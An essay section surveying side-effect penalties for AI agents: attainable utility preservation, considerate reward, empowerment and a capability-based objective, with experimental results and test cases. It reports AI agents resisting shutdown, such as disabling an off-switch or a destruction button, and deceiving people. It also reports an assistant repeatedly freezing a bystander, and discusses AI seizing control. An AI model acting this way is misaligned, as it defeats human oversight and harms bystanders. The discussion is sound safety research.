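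### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how well the robot could achieve various goals instead of which situations it could reach. The designer gives the robot some auxiliary goals, often chosen at random, and the robot learns how well it could achieve each. The penalty is the sum of the changes in these abilities, counting both increases and decreases, divided by what the robot could have attained by doing nothing.

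Suppose doing nothing leaves three auxiliary goals at 10, 8 and 6, which add up to 24.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Action that hinders goal 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6/24 = 0.25 |
| Action that helps goal 2 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6/24 = 0.25 |
| Action that ends everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24/24 = 1 |

Turner usually gave the penalty a weight of 0.67 in experiments where finishing the task earned 1 point. At that weight, hindering or helping goal 2 would lower the robot's score by about 0.17 points. Finishing the task also ended the run, so the robot could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and received the full penalty of 1 before weighting. With any weight above 1, the weighted penalty exceeded the reward for finishing, so the robot never finished.

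Most people would not call it harm when someone becomes better able to do something. Turner penalizes such gains to discourage a robot from disabling its off-switch. If the robot is about to be switched off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch can only increase what it can achieve. A penalty for decreases alone would allow that.

Turner compared several versions of the method on five small grid puzzles, each with one side effect to avoid.

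| Side effect to avoid | Versions that failed |
|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; starting-situation baseline; penalty for decreases only |
| Saving a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Baseline of never having acted |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Starting-situation baseline |

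AUP with the step-by-step baseline passed all five puzzles, as long as the robot could plan several steps ahead. Turner thinks that relative reachability would pass too if it used the same baseline and penalized increases in reachability as well as decreases. The puzzles are therefore better evidence for using that baseline and penalizing increases than for measuring goals instead of situations.

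As Filan pointed out, AUP measures only the robot's abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which proposes a safeguard based on harm to the recipient of care, likewise describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options". In the second puzzle, a collision removes the person from the grid. The robot avoids the collision because it would change what the robot can bring about later, which is also why it avoids wedging the crate. It would have the same reason to avoid a mannequin that disappeared on contact.

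### Results in the Game of Life

The grid puzzles had only dozens of possible situations. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a game with billions. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earned points for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The grid also contained fragile green patterns. These had no effect on the agent's points, but the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

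The table compares AUP with an agent that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

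These were good results for their time, especially as AUP used only one auxiliary goal. That goal came from a small network that had learned to compress pictures of the game into a single number, so it was not completely arbitrary. When Turner and colleagues used a cruder random goal, AUP worked well on the task with random growth but only slightly reduced side effects on the others. They were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals also worked less well than one. The agents also played the same levels they had trained on.

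An agent with a simpler penalty for any change to the starting grid protected the green cells better than AUP on two of the tasks, but it earned less reward. The experiment shows that AUP can protect something its designers didn't mention in the reward, but not whether it protects what people mind losing, because the game includes no one who could mind a loss.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several evaluators, such as smaller models, and penalizes actions that change those scores relative to a cautious default.

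### Penalties that consider other people

A designer who cares about people's abilities could measure them directly. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues take the future reward that others can expect once a robot has finished, multiply it by a "caring coefficient", and add the result to the robot's own reward.

Suppose a robot has borrowed the only hammer in a workshop. If it returns the hammer, it loses 1 point and the next worker's expected score rises from 2 points to 10. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the worker's gain, returning the hammer is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points to the robot, less than the 1 point it would lose, so it keeps the hammer. With a coefficient of 0.2, returning the hammer is worth 1.6 points, so the robot returns it.

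The robot only needs to know the probabilities of who will come next and what they will want. The measure is goal-based if the robot is certain of the worker's goal, and close to option-based if it considers a wide range of goals equally likely. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes making others worse off but doesn't reward making them better off, and one that considers only the person who would end up worst off.

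### Empowerment

Other researchers prefer to leave out people's goals. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future situation. This is the most one could learn about where the agent ends up from knowing what it did. Someone at a crossroads with four roads to different towns has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four roads lead to the same town, the person still has four roads to choose from but zero empowerment.

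This makes empowerment different from reachability. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, point out that a situation can remain reachable even when other agents, rather than the person, determine whether it comes about. For example, a man whose family chooses every meal may still eat all the dishes he used to, but his choices no longer affect which one he gets. Only empowerment would show a loss here, which fits the finding that people will pay to make their own decisions.

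Empowerment has already served as a goal for AI assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that fills in predictable code and stops where the code becomes hard to predict, leaving the important design decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't try to infer what the program is for.

### An objective modelled on capabilities

Empowerment measures a person's influence but not whether they could use it to achieve anything in particular. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace it with a measure inspired by Sen's capability approach. The AI system considers every goal a person might conceivably have, without guessing which ones they do have. For each goal it estimates *C*, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

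*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*²,

where the sum runs over all the goals. Someone who can bring about any of four outcomes for certain has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of power. Someone who would have only an even chance of whichever one they tried for has log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes a few reliable options worth more than many doubtful ones.

Taking the logarithm also solves the problem of the hundred vases. If a person could bring about any arrangement of the unbroken vases, each breakage halves the number of attainable outcomes and lowers the logarithm by exactly one bit, so breaking the tenth vase counts as much as breaking the first.

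When several people are involved, those with the least power count most, and a parameter controls how much more they count. If it is set to 2 and four people each have only a choice between two outcomes, giving three of them unlimited power can't justify taking away the fourth person's choice.

*C* depends on how people actually behave, so it can allow for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would offer people a limited menu when a longer one would only confuse them. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before carrying out an order. The students who wanted to see the email before the agent sent it would presumably have approved of this check. The robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it estimated that the person would very probably not use them for self-harm.

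Some other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to reach. Sharma and colleagues would count such deception as disempowerment in itself. Heitzig and Potham derived some of these behaviors from toy models and conjectured others, and they have not yet tested the objective with real people.

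### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that maximizes only its user's options may reduce everyone else's. For instance, if a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, the rest of the team will find it harder to meet. Yang and colleagues studied this in simulations with a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it.

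The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it empowers the user | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
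| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives could be due to chance in the top two rows but not in the bottom two. The assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when helping with an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowering assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain by stopping them.

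This is a useful warning that a goal-based assistant can be right about what its user wants and still treat everyone else as an obstacle. But the figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was. A random assistant would presumably have moved it eventually. Many people would call leaving the box a failure to help rather than a harm, as Bradley did in the case of Batman keeping the golf clubs. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box would count as no loss.

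Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 106 layouts in which an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone therefore has to decide how to weigh a bystander's options against a user's success. The study can't help with that decision because its bystanders were simulated and had no feelings about losing options.

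### What each measure would penalize

The five test cases from the beginning can show how closely these measures match human judgments. Suppose a robot causes the event in each case. The last column assumes that the robot knows what the people involved want.

| Case | Robot's abilities (AUP) | People's options (empowerment) | People's goals (considerate reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of severe pain, then full recovery | Almost nothing | Slight, while the pain lasts | Large, if it covers the hour itself |
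| The painting studio closes | Some, if auxiliary goals involve it | A lasting loss | None for the runner, unless she may want to paint |
| The man in the locked room | Very little | Clear, until the door is unlocked | None |
| A brother falls gravely ill | Some, if auxiliary goals depend on him | His loss but not his sister's | His loss and hers |
| A man loses the use of his legs | Some, if auxiliary goals depend on him | Large and permanent | Large by his old goals, perhaps small by his new ones |

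AUP does worst on the locked room. It only lightly penalizes changes that the robot can easily reverse, and a robot with the key can unlock the door at any time, even though the man can't. The penalty is also too light for any other robot that takes control of something people need and keeps the ability to give it back. An empowerment measure avoids this problem if its horizon is long enough to include the man's walk to the door. Yang and colleagues used a horizon of only three steps.

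Pain is difficult for all the option-based measures. Freedom from pain may be among the goals that Heitzig and Potham's robot considers, but it is one of an enormous number, and after an hour the person can attain it again. Even the considerate reward can miss pain, because its basic form counts only what others can expect after the robot has finished, and by then the pain may be over. A designer would need Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' other version, which also counts what people experience while the robot is working.

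The example of the sick brother shows a more basic problem. Heitzig and Potham require that a person's power depend on how many goals they can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals these are. Suppose the sister has no influence over her brother's health. Before the robot infects him, the goal "my brother is well" is certain to come true for her and the goal "my brother is ill" is certain not to. Afterwards the reverse is true, so the two changes cancel out and her power stays the same. The measure does count the brother's own loss, which will often be enough to stop the robot. But it treats his illness as neutral for her, though it is probably the worst thing that happens to her that year. In surveys, people rank the health of close relatives near the top of what they want.

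The option-based measures do better with the man who can no longer walk. They record a lasting loss even if he becomes cheerful again, which matches the judgment of many patients, who would give up months or years of life for a cure. It is less clear whether the measures are right about the studio. People will pay a little to keep an option they don't expect to use, but probably much less than they would pay to keep an option they love, and a simple count of options weights both equally.

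### Whether a penalty has to match human intuition

If a penalty doesn't measure what people mind, it will protect the wrong things. A hospital robot that kept every unused corridor accessible but ignored pain would be bad at its job, even if it incurred little penalty. Turner's account of why events feel important was meant to prevent this by basing the penalty on what people care about. If people don't judge losses as that account describes, the basis for the penalty is weaker.

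A defender of the penalty could reply that it was never supposed to detect every harm. A reader of *Reframing Impact* separated two claims in the series: that impactful things feel different from other things, and that a good measure should guard against almost any badly specified objective. The second could be true even if the first were false. Turner had regarded any discovery about people in general as just a bonus. If the aim is to stop a powerful system from seizing control of the electricity grid, it hardly matters that the penalty overlooks an hour of pain, because almost any measure of the system's own power would register the seizure.

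AUP passed the off-switch test, its most distinctive success, because it penalizes gains in the ability to pursue goals. People don't regard such gains as harmful, so a designer who insisted on matching everyday judgments would have removed that penalty.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives this position some mathematical support. It proves in a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an incomplete description of what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless the description is astronomically long. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a short description can make things better than they are now, so in that model designers can avoid catastrophe without describing human values in full. The proof concerns limits on an agent's capabilities rather than penalties for side effects, so it supports the general strategy but doesn't show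 that AUP is a way to carry it out.

This is a good reply if catastrophe is the only concern, but it has two weaknesses. First, a system that is safe only in this sense could still injure people while doing ordinary jobs, so its owners would need separate protection against everyday harm. Second, a penalty that departs from human judgment by blocking things nobody minds will annoy its users. Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers might cut corners on safety where AUP reduced performance. The easiest way to do so is to lower the penalty's weight, which also weakens the protection against catastrophe.

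Turner had already expressed little enthusiasm for using such penalties to restrain advanced AI, partly because of this competitive pressure and partly because limiting each system's impact may not stop many systems together from gradually taking the world in a direction nobody chose.

Krakovna has defended a position between these two, doubting that a measure can be both useful and entirely free of human values. If a designer picked goals at random from everything physically possible, most would concern things like the positions of air molecules, and a penalty based on them would mostly protect the air. Turner disagreed, arguing that more power helps with almost any goal, so the choice of goals matters little. The Game of Life results give each of them some support. One arbitrary goal was enough to protect many of the green patterns, but a cruder one often gave much less protection.

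Krakovna thinks a measure doesn't need to be free of values, only easier to design than a system that learns human values in full. She mentions two ways to design such a measure. A robot could infer some of what people care about from the state of a room. If vases on a busy route are intact, for example, people have probably been taking care not to break them. Or the designer could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people want and rely on the robot to generalize to the rest.

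That seems the most reasonable standard, and it is less demanding than it sounds because it needs only a sample of goals. Formal definitions of harm, such as the one by Beckers and colleagues, need a utility for every outcome, which the designer of a general-purpose robot doesn't have. Freedom from severe pain would be on almost anyone's list of goals, and adding it would correct the worst error in the first test case.

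A little knowledge of what people want would also help with the sick brother. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their robot could begin by treating all goals alike and gradually give more weight to the goals people turn out to have. With equal weights of 0.5 on "well" and "ill", the brother's illness leaves the sister's weighted total at 0.5. If the robot is only 80% sure that she wants him well, the total falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The robot can then recognize that making him ill would be bad for her without knowing how much she loves him or how his health compares with her job or her running.
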